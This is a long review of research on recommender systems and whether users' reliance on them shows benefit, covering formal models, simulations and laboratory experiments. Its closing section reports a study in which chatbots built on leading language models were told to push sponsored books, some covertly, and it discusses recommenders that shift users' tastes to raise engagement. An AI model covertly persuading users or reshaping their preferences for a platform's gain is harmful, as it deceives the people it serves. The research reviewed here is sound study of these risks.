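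A platform usually doesn't know what the user would otherwise do. Anwar and colleagues prove that in this case it should recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, counting both the chance that she takes it and what she gets if she doesn't. In the example, it should recommend the science show unless the chance that she would otherwise be revising is above 62.5%. To apply the rule, a platform needs to separate enrichment from temptation. Anwar and colleagues do this by comparing people's ratings with their choices, assuming that people give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing one. The platform also needs an estimate of how enriching the outside options are, perhaps from a short survey.

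Anwar and colleagues tested the rule on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. It beat four simpler methods in all the scenarios they reported, even when the system had to estimate enrichment and temptation from past behaviour. The value of an engagement-based recommender depended on what its users would otherwise have been doing. Ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone when the platform's items were on average more enriching but less tempting than the alternatives, because it kept people away from something worse. When the platform's items were less enriching than the alternatives, ranking by clicks drew people away from better activities.

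The rule performed best again in a test using MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. MovieLens doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so Anwar and colleagues reconstructed choices from the dates of the ratings. They assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone, then simulated viewers who chose according to the model. The test therefore shows that the rule can work with realistic tastes, but not that real viewers choose in this way. Anwar and colleagues also expect the model to fit Netflix or YouTube better than a social feed, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

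### Return visits as a signal

Reopening an app after closing it may be less impulsive than watching one more video. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes using when people return to infer whether they benefit. All four researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

They use a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here, the events are visits. Each session raises the rate of later visits in two ways, one through impulse and one through the value that the user got from it:

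visit rate = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

The sum runs over past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The constant μ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. Each session directly triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through value, and both depend on what she saw. The two effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and the key assumption is that impulse fades faster.

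In most of their simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. If the unit of time is a day, 2% of the visits that a session triggers through impulse come more than a day later, compared with 37% of those it triggers through value. If α₁ equals α₂, late returns are 20 times as likely to come from value as from impulse. The system can learn which items the user values by comparing the content of sessions that led to late returns with the content of those that led only to quick ones.

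Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will separate the two effects if they fade at different rates and some technical conditions hold. One of these, which many real recommenders would violate, is that what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. In the simulations, ranking by estimated value gave the user the highest utility possible, while ranking by value and impulse together gave her little more than half as much when the two were even slightly opposed.

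These results come entirely from synthetic data. To test how the gap between fading rates affects accuracy, the researchers used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike. A more serious problem is that habits can last. The method cannot distinguish the two effects when they fade at the same rate, and the model excludes long-term addiction altogether. Agarwal and colleagues cite two works as evidence that long-term retention rises with utility, but one is the Netflix paper, in which the link from retention to value was an assumption.

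Return visits are also linked to session length. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people on one platform came back sooner after longer sessions. The median gap before the next visit was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The data are observational, so either good content or a strong impulse could have caused both the long session and the early return. Agarwal and colleagues' model might attribute a return a few hours sooner to impulse. The same study found that saving items and exploring them in depth predicted retention better than large amounts of shallow browsing.

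Companies already optimise for return visits. Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, uses a method that favours content likely to bring people back. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this method improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. The result shows that a recommender can change how often people return, but it doesn't explain why they do. Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a platform could gain daily users by making sessions more moreish.

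### What it costs users to steer the system

Users may be able to correct the system themselves by refusing what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In his model, the user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, the impulsive self decides how long to stay with it, and the algorithm is designed to maximize engagement.

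One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 8, and that the singer keeps her listening twice as long. The algorithm offers the singer. If she accepts every time, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing on this occasion, but the algorithm learns what kind of listener she is and offers calm music from then on. She has given up 8 to gain 2 on each later occasion. Refusing pays only if the number of occasions she effectively takes into account is greater than

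r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) that of the tempting one. Here the threshold is 10/2, or 5. If the singer were worth 9.5 to her, it would be 20. A listener who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm has no reason to offer anything else. Her record then looks like that of a devoted fan.

The threshold applies when too few listeners share her tastes to affect what the algorithm offers by default. If enough listeners share them, the algorithm may offer calm music from the start. A button for showing disinterest also helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because she can tell the algorithm what she wants without giving up all the music on offer. If the nuisance counts as a loss of 1, the threshold in the example falls from 5 to 3.5.

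Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategies. Real users have to discover both their own tastes and how the system responds, so steering the algorithm is probably harder than the model implies. The result weakens the defence that dissatisfied users could easily have trained their recommender to do better.

### Which self counts

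These models measure benefit by what the user's reflective self wants, or by something close to it. The woman who watches five more videos than she intended loses 5 because Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the extra videos are worth nothing to her. She might reply that she enjoyed them and was wrong to plan to stop after ten.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to this way of measuring welfare throughout behavioural economics. When people's choices are inconsistent, economists often treat some of them as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen had she reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this "preference purification" assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that there is no good psychological reason to believe in one. A user might say that ten videos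 are right for her in the morning and twenty after a hard day. There may then be no fact about which number is her true preference, and so no true value of q in the model. The objection is especially strong against Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the reflective self calculates the expected value of a whole session, including her own future lapses.

Collins reviews Sugden's contractarian alternative in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*. Sugden looks for arrangements that people could each agree to as being in their own interest, and he values the opportunity to choose whatever one turns out to want. By that standard, a recommender that hid the cat videos for the user's own good would take a valuable opportunity from her.

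The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion in 2009 that doesn't require an inner self. One option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the second when both are available. If her choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other, unless independent evidence shows that she misunderstood one of the choices. Suppose she sets a limit of ten videos at noon and overrides it at midnight. The noon choice doesn't count for more just because she made it calmly. An analyst could discard the midnight choice if, say, autoplay had started the next video before she noticed. Critics can answer that deciding what counts as a misunderstanding depends again on an idea of correct reasoning. But if the criterion is right, it also undermines the inference from reliance to benefit, because her midnight viewing counts no more than her noon limit.

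*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by separating procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. If purified preferences are those she would have with coherent attitudes, they don't require a second agent inside her. But coherence may not pick out a single answer, since she could resolve the conflict by stopping at ten videos or by giving up her intention to stop.

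Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender must serve one self or the other, and that ranking by clicks is also a choice. They suggest letting users decide when they join whether they want a system based on enrichment or one based on engagement. They predict that users would always choose enrichment, because the self making the decision is the one whose goals enrichment serves. The platform then wouldn't have to judge for them. But the answer would depend largely on when users were asked, since the same person might choose differently at midnight, halfway through a series.

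## Theory and simulation: reliance that changes users and the data about them

The models described so far mostly take the user's tastes, and the system's information about them, as given, but reliance can change both. When people follow recommendations, their purchases become weaker evidence of what they like. They also get less practice at choosing for themselves, and their tastes may shift. These effects build up over time, so recommendations could stop serving the interests of users who initially had good reason to follow them.

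### Learning from purchases the system caused

A recommender that learns from purchases needs some purchases that it didn't cause. Yeung (2015), in *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, simulated 2,000 users and 100 products to find out how many it needs. Each user has one taste, such as thrillers, and each product suits one taste. Each user owns a fixed number of products, seven in the main version. At each step, a randomly chosen user gets a new product and discards an old one at random. Sometimes she chooses the new product herself, and she always picks one that suits her. Otherwise she takes whatever the system recommends.

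The system has data on what each user owns, but not on their tastes. It treats two products as similar if many users own both, and it recommends the product most similar to those the user already has. If most people choose for themselves, thriller fans own mostly thrillers, so the system groups thrillers together. But if most people follow recommendations, their collections fill up with whatever the system happened to suggest earlier, and it treats these accidental combinations as if they reflected users' tastes.

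Yeung found that when users made too few of their own choices, recommendations were no better than random, so with ten tastes only about one in ten suited the user. Accuracy jumped to 100% once the share of choices users made themselves passed a threshold, which was about 73% in one setting with ten tastes. Accuracy rose more gradually with a different measure of similarity, which discounts popular products. Yeung attributes the perfect accuracy to the assumption that everyone has a single taste. When he gave each user two tastes, the system recommended too few products matching the taste that the user chose less often, even though users made 95% of their choices themselves.

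The usual test of accuracy did not detect this failure. Researchers typically hide some of a user's purchases and check whether the algorithm ranks them above other products. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. When Yeung's users rarely chose for themselves, the system scored about 0.5 against their true tastes but much higher against their hidden purchases, because they had bought what it showed them. As users chose for themselves more often, the score against true tastes rose and the score against hidden purchases fell, until the two were equal. A company that tracked only the score against purchases would think its recommender was improving as its users became more reliant on it.

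Yeung repeated the exercise with MovieLens ratings from 944 users on 1,683 films. A film counted as suiting a user if she had rated it at least 3 out of 5. Accuracy again rose as users chose more films themselves, but without the abrupt jump. It fell when they chose almost everything themselves, because they had already found most of the films that suited them. The usual test again overstated accuracy, most of all when true accuracy was lowest.

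His remedy is to give more weight to products that users chose for themselves. Counting each of these twice let the system reach perfect accuracy with less independent choice, and the MovieLens results also improved. A real platform could try this by giving more weight to films that members found through search, although members may search for a film because it was recommended to them earlier. The 73% threshold doesn't carry over to real services, where people turn down many suggestions and their refusals reveal something about their tastes.

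In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulate 100 users who keep more of their own judgement. "Algorithmic confounding" means that a platform learns from behaviour its recommendations influenced, without accounting for that influence. Each user knows, on average, 98% of an item's value to her, but also favours items near the top of the list. She picks the tenth item over the first only if it looks more than six times as valuable.

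Chaney and colleagues measured how far each user's choices overlapped with those of the user the system considered most similar. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things. The researchers therefore compared the overlap with that under an ideal recommender that knew every item's true value. When they trained the systems once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When the systems retrained at every step on all the data so far, overlap kept rising, with no matching rise in the utility users got from their choices. Users who did worst compared with the ideal tended to be those whose choices had converged most. The simulation held tastes fixed, so users' behavior converged even though their tastes did not. In a preliminary test, reweighting the data to correct for the system's influence raised users' utility and reduced the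 convergence.

Researchers who test recommenders on real data face the same problem. Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, point out that MovieLens is itself a recommender. New users must rate 15 films from a restricted list, most of them well known, before they can use the full system, and after that they mainly rate what it shows them. Nearly half of the users they studied entered all their ratings within a single day. Which films counted as suiting a user in Yeung's test therefore depended partly on an earlier recommender.

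### Losing the ability to choose alone

Yeung's users always choose well on their own, so a recommender could save them effort but never find them anything better. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, assume that choosing alone is hard. A viewer knows some of a film's features in advance, such as genre and length, but discovers others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching it. She also has to learn from experience how much she cares about each feature. The recommender has other people's ratings, which reflect the features she can't see in advance. The ratings also let it describe films by a small number of underlying factors, so it has less to learn about her.

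Rafieian and Zuo compare a user who always chooses for herself with one who always follows the recommender. They measure each user's regret, the total amount by which her choices fall short of the best available film. Let g be the average gap between the best film for her and the best one that she could identify in advance if she knew her own tastes perfectly. After T choices, the expected regret of the independent user is at least gT, while that of the dependent user is at most √(2σ²rHT). Following the recommender therefore gains a user at least

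gT − √(2σ²rHT)

Here σ measures the random variation in how much she enjoys a film, r is the number of factors, and H is the system's initial uncertainty about which film is best for her. The first term grows in proportion to T and the second only in proportion to the square root of T, so following the recommendations is better for her in the long run whenever g is above zero.

For films, Rafieian and Zuo set σ at 0.5 and r at 40. If the catalogue has 1,000 titles and the system starts with no information about the user, the formula guarantees a gain after about 140 choices when g is one star and after about 550 when g is half a star. These are worst cases, so the gain may well come sooner. The user doesn't have to dislike searching or have weak self-control to become dependent. She follows the recommender because it has information that she lacks.

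Rafieian and Zuo then used MovieLens to see whether the gain appears within a realistic number of choices. They took 400 users who had each rated more than 420 films, and set aside 20 of each user's films. Each method of choosing picked one of the 20, and they compared the user's rating of that film with her highest rating among the 20. The recommender soon did better than a simulated viewer who knew her own tastes from the start. Its advantage over a simulated viewer who was still learning hers was largest for people with moderately unusual tastes. Average ratings already served mainstream viewers well, and the most unusual viewers had too few others like them for the system to learn from.

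This test probably overstates the recommender's advantage. The simulated viewer who "knows her tastes" only applies a formula based on 50 descriptive tags and the film's average rating, whereas a real viewer may have seen the trailer or know that she can't face anything sad tonight. People who rate more than 420 films are also unusual, and MovieLens's own recommender had already filtered the films they rated.

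Dependent users learned about their own tastes more slowly than independent users did, which left them worse at choosing without the recommender. Rafieian and Zuo measure this effect with "counterfactual regret", the regret a dependent user would incur if she had to choose alone in a given period, using only what she had learned so far. It was consistently higher than the regret of users who had chosen for themselves all along.

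These results support both sides of the dispute about reliance. Dependent users did get better films, and they were right to follow the recommender. But dependence also makes the benefit look larger than it is. Suppose a woman who follows a recommender watches films worth 4.2 stars to her on average. If it disappeared tomorrow, the films she chose herself would average only 3.6, but they would average 3.9 if she had been choosing her own for years. Her gain is 0.6 stars compared with how well she can choose now, but only 0.3 compared with how well she could have chosen without the recommender. An experiment that took it away from her would measure a gain of 0.6.

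In Rafieian and Zuo's simulation, making the recommender unavailable at random 30% of the time removed most of this harm. Users became about as good at choosing alone as those who had never had it, and the films they watched were nearly as good as those of fully dependent users. The choices they made alone would also give a platform some of the independent data that Yeung's system lacked. But real viewers might resent losing recommendations this often, and users in the simulation could not leave the service. Rafieian and Zuo also assume that tastes are fixed and that the recommender has the same goal as the user. They suggest a long randomised experiment to test their findings.

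### Recommendations that change tastes

A slight preference can grow if the recommender responds to it. Suppose a woman likes cooking videos slightly more than travel videos, by 55 points to 45, and each video she watches moves her taste one point towards its subject. If the system always shows her favourite subject, she will see only cooking, and after 30 videos her taste will be 85 to 15. If it shows each subject in proportion to her taste, she will end at about 59 to 41 on average. Under the first system, her final taste would look like a strong preference for cooking that she had all along.

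*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021) analyses this process, which it calls preference amplification. In its model, users drift towards recommendations that match their tastes and away from those that don't. Even if the drift is mild, their tastes never settle unless something outside the process intervenes. The effect is stronger when recommendations are less random. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reaches a similar result for a recommender that treats tastes as fixed, although its recommendations pull them towards what it shows. Under some conditions, the recommender still learns what users like. But the more it favours items already predicted to succeed over trying others, the more it can polarise users' preferences.

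A recommender can also have an incentive to change users' tastes. Some people are easier to engage than others, perhaps because they like a subject with plenty of content, so a system that maximises engagement over a long period may do better by making other users more like them, even if no engineer intends this. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect such shifts before a company releases a new recommender. The method trains a model on users' past choices to estimate what each person wants and how those wants change, then simulates how the same people would change under the new system.

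They judge a shift by comparing it with changes they consider fairly safe. One standard is the user's initial preferences, and another is her "natural" preferences, which they define as those she would develop if the system showed her items at random. They then train a recommender that loses points for choosing items that would be worth little by these standards.

The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually come to prefer whatever they expect the system to serve well. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured against three sets of preferences.

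| What the recommender maximises | Value by users' current preferences | Value by their initial preferences | Value by their "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalties for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Maximising long-term engagement gave users the most value as judged by their current preferences, but slightly negative value by their initial ones. These figures assume exact knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues had to estimate those changes from past choices, they valued the long-term recommender at 1.28 by initial preferences, instead of −0.08. The penalised recommender still scored well above the unpenalised one in these estimates.

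The researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender could do better by changing users' tastes, so it shows that the danger is possible but not how common it is. Their "natural" standard is also open to question. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) studies users who move towards content they agree with and away from content they disagree with. It cites earlier work on this model which found that even randomly chosen content eventually polarises a population.

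There is much less evidence from real people. Laboratory experiments have found that showing people a rating for an item changes how they value it. In an experiment on a large video recommender, Bhagat and colleagues lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who consistently saw many of them. Overall engagement rose by 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing these users more of this content than interested them, but not that it had changed their tastes.

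An experiment on X comes closer to showing a change in the users themselves. Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and his colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that switching the other way produced no comparable change, and that neither switch affected which party people identified with. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed also started following conservative activists, and many still followed them after leaving it.

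This asymmetry matters for interpreting other experiments. ABC Color's *El algoritmo de X impulsa opiniones más conservadoras, según estudio* (2026) explains that earlier large experiments, including one with Meta, found that turning the algorithm off had little effect on political attitudes, but couldn't show whether the algorithm had already shaped them. The X experiment, though, concerns political opinions on one platform, and such opinions, for example about inflation, aren't tastes for kinds of content. The new accounts that people followed are closer to such tastes.

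### Which preferences should count

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, whether the long-term recommender served its users depended on which of their preferences it was judged by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems in general. In one of its examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a system showed them to him, he would become a believer and want more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him, and each later one is worth +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximises the sum of his evaluations at the time of each exposure would convert him, because the total is positive from the third exposure onwards.

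The conversion would be even easier to approve if it were judged by his final preferences. Judging by his initial preferences would protect him, but it would also block changes that he might come to value. It can even require a change that the person will hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. A system designed to satisfy his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

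Recommenders can also hold people to their past interests in smaller ways. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about an illness while a friend waits for test results. The feed may keep showing content about the illness even after the results prove reassuring. In October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, and Trattner asks what happens when an instruction conflicts with what the user does next.

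Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find faults in all. The most cautious standard allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as having no system, according to every set of preferences she might come to have. This rules out converting Bob. But where those preferences conflict sharply, the only system that passes may be one that does nothing.

The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust some later preferences. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes, so it decides they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available through a process the person doesn't notice or control, unlike deliberately training oneself to want something else. A listener whose playlist has offered little but quiet piano music for a year may have adapted in this sense. Elster suggests that adaptive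 preferences tend to reverse when the options change back, while those that come from learning tend to last. To test which kind hers is, one could give her a month of varied music and see what she chooses. The X experiment is not a clean test of this kind, because the accounts people had started to follow still shaped their chronological feeds.

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy defended habitual consumption in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their theory, a person's underlying tastes never change. Past consumption builds up a habit, which can lower her well-being while making further consumption more attractive, and she takes this into account from the start. Suppose an evening of reading is worth 5 to a woman and her first evening on a video app would be worth 6. Once she has the habit, an evening on the app is worth 4, and reading is worth only 2 because she is restless.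 She is then right to choose the app every evening, although without the habit she would get 5 from reading instead of 4 from the app.

If she foresaw all this and started anyway, Becker and Murphy would conclude that she cared little about the future, or that something such as a divorce had made her evenings without the app worse than usual. Starting would then have been the best choice by her own standards, and forcing her to stop could make her unhappier. But this argument assumes that she foresaw the habit. If she didn't, her nightly use shows only that she prefers the app to evenings without it, which the app itself has made worse. The two-selves model has the same weakness, since its user is protected only if she can predict her own lapses.

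A defender of recommenders might reply that education and friendship change tastes too. A student who learns to love opera on a course may not have wanted to hear any beforehand, but few people would say that the course wronged her. Carroll and colleagues accept that influence can be the purpose of a service, as with tutoring or therapy. They also show that the same mathematical model can describe either a harmful influence or a welcome one, so whether a change of taste is legitimate depends on facts that the model leaves out.

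One such fact is how the change came about. The student knows that someone is trying to teach her, and she can ask for reasons. Her teacher presumably didn't choose opera because opera lovers are easier to keep enrolled, whereas a system that maximises long-term engagement may favour a taste because users who have it are easier to retain. The contrast isn't absolute, since friends often influence each other without giving reasons or even noticing, and a recommender could show users its objective.

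Someone defending the opera course also needn't rely on the student's satisfaction with her new taste. They could point to what she can now hear in the music, or to her still choosing opera when she could have anything else. Her preference is evidence for the course because she can compare opera with the alternatives. Rafieian and Zuo's dependent users have learned less about their own tastes than people who chose for themselves, so their satisfaction is a less informed judgement.

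## Laboratory experiments in which the better choice is known

Models show what users would do under certain assumptions. In a laboratory, researchers can observe how people actually use a recommender. They also design the options, so they know which one is better for a participant before she chooses. They can therefore measure how often she follows the recommendations separately from how much she gains by following them.

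These experiments still need a standard for "better". The safest is dominance, where two products are identical except that one costs more or does less. Hardly any account of a person's interests would favour the worse one. Other experimenters ask people what they want and score their choices against the answers. This allows more realistic choices, but the score is easier to dispute.

### Accepting a plainly worse product

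In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) relied mostly on dominance, meaning that one option was worse than another in some respect and better in none. In the first of their five experiments, 157 participants answered questions about their phone use and travel habits, waited while a system seemed to process the answers, and then chose one of six portable chargers. The system ignored the answers and recommended two good chargers to some participants, inferior versions of those chargers to others, and nothing to a third group. In a later version of the task, one inferior charger cost $30.99 instead of $24.99 but was otherwise identical to the better one, and the other gave 3.5 charges instead of 4 for the same price. The better chargers were always among the options.

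Without recommendations, 9% of participants chose an inferior charger. With good recommendations 8% did, and with bad ones 49%.

To rule out inattention as the cause, Banker and Khetani had some of the 143 participants in a second experiment choose headphones once before seeing any recommendation. Of those who then received a bad recommendation, 77% had picked the best pair the first time, but only 60% picked it the second time. All the headphones cost the same, so nobody could have taken a high price as a sign of quality. In a third experiment, with 533 people, 45% of those given bad recommendations chose an inferior charger, compared with 6% of those given none. The pattern was the same whether the chargers differed on two attributes or nine, so the effort of comparing them didn't explain the result either.

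The researchers' own explanation is that people defer when they think the algorithm knows more than they do. They tested it on 120 students who imagined choosing a treatment for a muscle injury. Half of the students first compared every pair of treatments, which gave them a sense of expertise. Among the others, 76% took a recommended treatment when the system was described as highly developed, and 50% when it was described as new. Students who had made the comparisons were no more likely to follow the system when it was described as highly developed. The evidence that deference led to worse choices is weaker. Among the students without practice, 21% chose the inferior treatment on the advice of the highly developed system and 4% on the advice of the new one, a difference of about six people. The treatment classed as inferior was also a $120 physiotherapist rather than a $50 doctor, and choosing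 the physiotherapist for a muscle injury is not clearly a mistake.

In the headphone experiment, people who took the inferior recommendation reported an average confidence of 69%, compared with 84% for the others. Asking about confidence might therefore have revealed a problem that sales figures would not show. In the last experiment, 200 people shopped with a system that recommended only inferior chargers, and some of them first read an article warning about false information online. On a suspicious-looking website, the article reduced the share who chose an inferior charger from 35% to 18%, a result of borderline statistical significance. On an ordinary website, it had no significant effect.

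One could argue that deferring is a sensible habit, because a system that appears to have studied a shopper's answers may use information missing from the product list, and following every recommendation will help on average if most are good. The first experiment gives a rough idea of how many would have to be good. Good recommendations lowered the share of inferior choices by less than one percentage point, which may be chance, while bad ones raised it by 40 points. At those rates, a shopper would be better off with no recommender if more than about 2% of its suggestions were bad. The threshold is this low because people nearly always avoided the inferior chargers without help, so good recommendations could barely improve their choices.

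### Rankings in a simulated shop

Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, gave 8,009 participants a shopping task in which help was useful. Human and Jones work for the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, and ran the experiment with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Participants visited a simulated shop with 432 invented headphones and earphones, 15 to a page. Before entering, they stated their budget and preferred features, and ranked these by importance. Human and Jones used the answers to score every product for every participant, so they knew which product scored highest for each person.

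The researchers assigned participants at random to eight versions of the shop, which used four orderings. One ordering was random. The consumer-focused ranking sorted products by the participant's own scores. The commercially focused ranking also used her preferences but favoured more expensive products. The income-based ranking ignored her preferences and used her household income to estimate what she might spend. The other four versions added a feature to one of these rankings, such as a "sponsored" label.

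| Ranking | Chose their top-scoring product | Average shortfall from the top score | Average spending compared with the top-scoring product | Found the site trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-focused | 19.3% | 0.80 | £3.41 more | 73% |
| Commercially focused | 6.6% | 1.12 | £7.96 more | 73% |
| Random | 2.6% | 3.42 | £15.60 less | 73% |
| Income-based | 1.5% | 4.82 | £17.17 more | 73% |

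The commercially focused ranking is an example of a recommender that is better for users than having none, but worse than the one that would serve them best. It led people to much closer matches than the random order did, but cost them £4.55 more than the consumer-focused ranking. The spending figure from the income-based version is less reliable because only that version let participants exceed their budget.

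Participants noticed when a ranking was irrelevant, but hardly noticed when it favoured the shop. Under the consumer-focused ranking, 80% agreed that the products reflected their preferences, compared with 77% under the commercial ranking and 70% under the income-based one. Trust was the same in all four groups until Human and Jones explained how each ranking worked. After that, 69% called the consumer-focused ranking trustworthy, and 59% said the same of the commercial one.

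Labels did little to protect people from overspending. When the products in first, second and fifth place were labelled "sponsored", the share of participants who chose one of them fell from 38% to 30%. But overspending fell only from £7.79 to £7.71, presumably because people who avoided the labelled products chose others from the same biased list. A banner explaining the consumer-focused ranking did not significantly change what people chose.

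The consumer-focused ranking was bound to do well in this experiment, because it sorted products by the same score that Human and Jones used to judge the choices. As a check, they showed participants the top-scoring product afterwards and asked those who had not chosen it whether they would switch. Under the random ranking, 66% would have switched, compared with 48% under the consumer-focused one. Including those who had already chosen the top-scoring product, about 61% of participants with the consumer-focused ranking were happy to keep their choice, compared with about 36% of those with the random one. The consumer-focused ranking therefore did help by participants' own judgement, though by much less than the scores suggest. Many of those who had not chosen their top-scoring product also said they had changed their minds about what they wanted.

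### Telling two algorithms apart

Each participant in the simulated shop saw only one ranking, so they could not compare it with another. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) let 284 people in the United States try two algorithms and then pay for the one they preferred. Some policy researchers have proposed that large platforms let users choose between recommenders, a proposal that depends on users being able to tell which one serves them.

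The items were lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. Schleef first measured each subject's attitude to risk and used it to calculate how much each lottery was worth to them. The "expected utility" algorithm ranked lotteries by that value. The "platform" algorithm also ranked a lottery lower the more the platform could expect to pay out on it. Suppose a cautious subject likes two lotteries equally, a safe one with an average payout of $4.50 and a risky one with an average payout of $5.50. The platform algorithm ranks the safe one higher because it costs the platform a dollar less on average.

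Subjects chose from ten lists made by each algorithm. They knew that "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" were different, but not how. They took the top lottery 45% of the time with the expected utility algorithm and 21% with the platform algorithm. This somewhat supports the inference from reliance to benefit, since people followed the recommender less when it served them worse. But following it less did not fully protect them, since for a subject who was indifferent to risk, the average payout of the chosen lottery still fell from about $6.00 to about $5.30.

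Schleef then gave each subject a dollar to spend on changing her chances of getting one algorithm or the other in ten final rounds. A 50–50 chance was free, and each percentage point either way cost two cents. On average, subjects spent 14 cents in favour of the expected utility algorithm. Their gains from it, their attitude to risk, the time they had saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3% of the variation in spending. The payments varied so widely that some subjects must have paid to get the algorithm that served them worse.

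The prices make this result harder to interpret. Paying the full dollar raised the chance of getting the preferred algorithm by 50 percentage points, so it was worthwhile only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other. Schleef calculated that the difference in payouts was less than $2 for every attitude to risk. A subject who understood both algorithms perfectly and cared only about money would therefore have paid nothing, as would one who noticed no difference between them. Subjects' payments suggest that they vaguely sensed one list was better but had little idea how much better.

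### Ratings that change what people like

In the experiments so far, the researchers determined what was good for participants before showing them a recommendation. But Adomavicius and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* that a recommendation can also change how much someone likes an item. In their experiments, people offered to pay more for songs displayed with higher predicted ratings, even though the researchers had assigned the ratings at random. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the same group asked people to rate television programmes straight after watching them. Participants' ratings moved towards the rating the system had displayed, though less so when they had reason to think the system unreliable.

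These results are direct evidence against condition 3, which requires that the system did not produce the preference that users act on. A high predicted rating is useful information about a song someone hasn't heard, and she may be right to pay more for the song because of it. But once she has watched a programme, a prediction of how much she will like it should add little to what she already knows.

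If a false rating made the programme more enjoyable, it arguably benefited the viewer. Her own rating can't show whether this happened, because she may have enjoyed the programme more or only answered differently. This defence is weaker for the songs, since people who pay more for the same song lose money whether or not they enjoy it more.

The influence also makes the system's mistakes look smaller. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars, but the system predicts five and she then gives it four. The system was wrong by two stars but records an error of one. If it learns from her answer, it will keep overestimating how much she likes such programmes.

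### Shopping assistants with something to sell

A chatbot can both display a product and argue for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. They randomly selected a fifth of the books each reader saw to be sponsored, and promoted these in five ways. The chatbots used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the choice of model made no significant difference. In the table, the detection score is the share of the books a reader identified as promoted that were in fact promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

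| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

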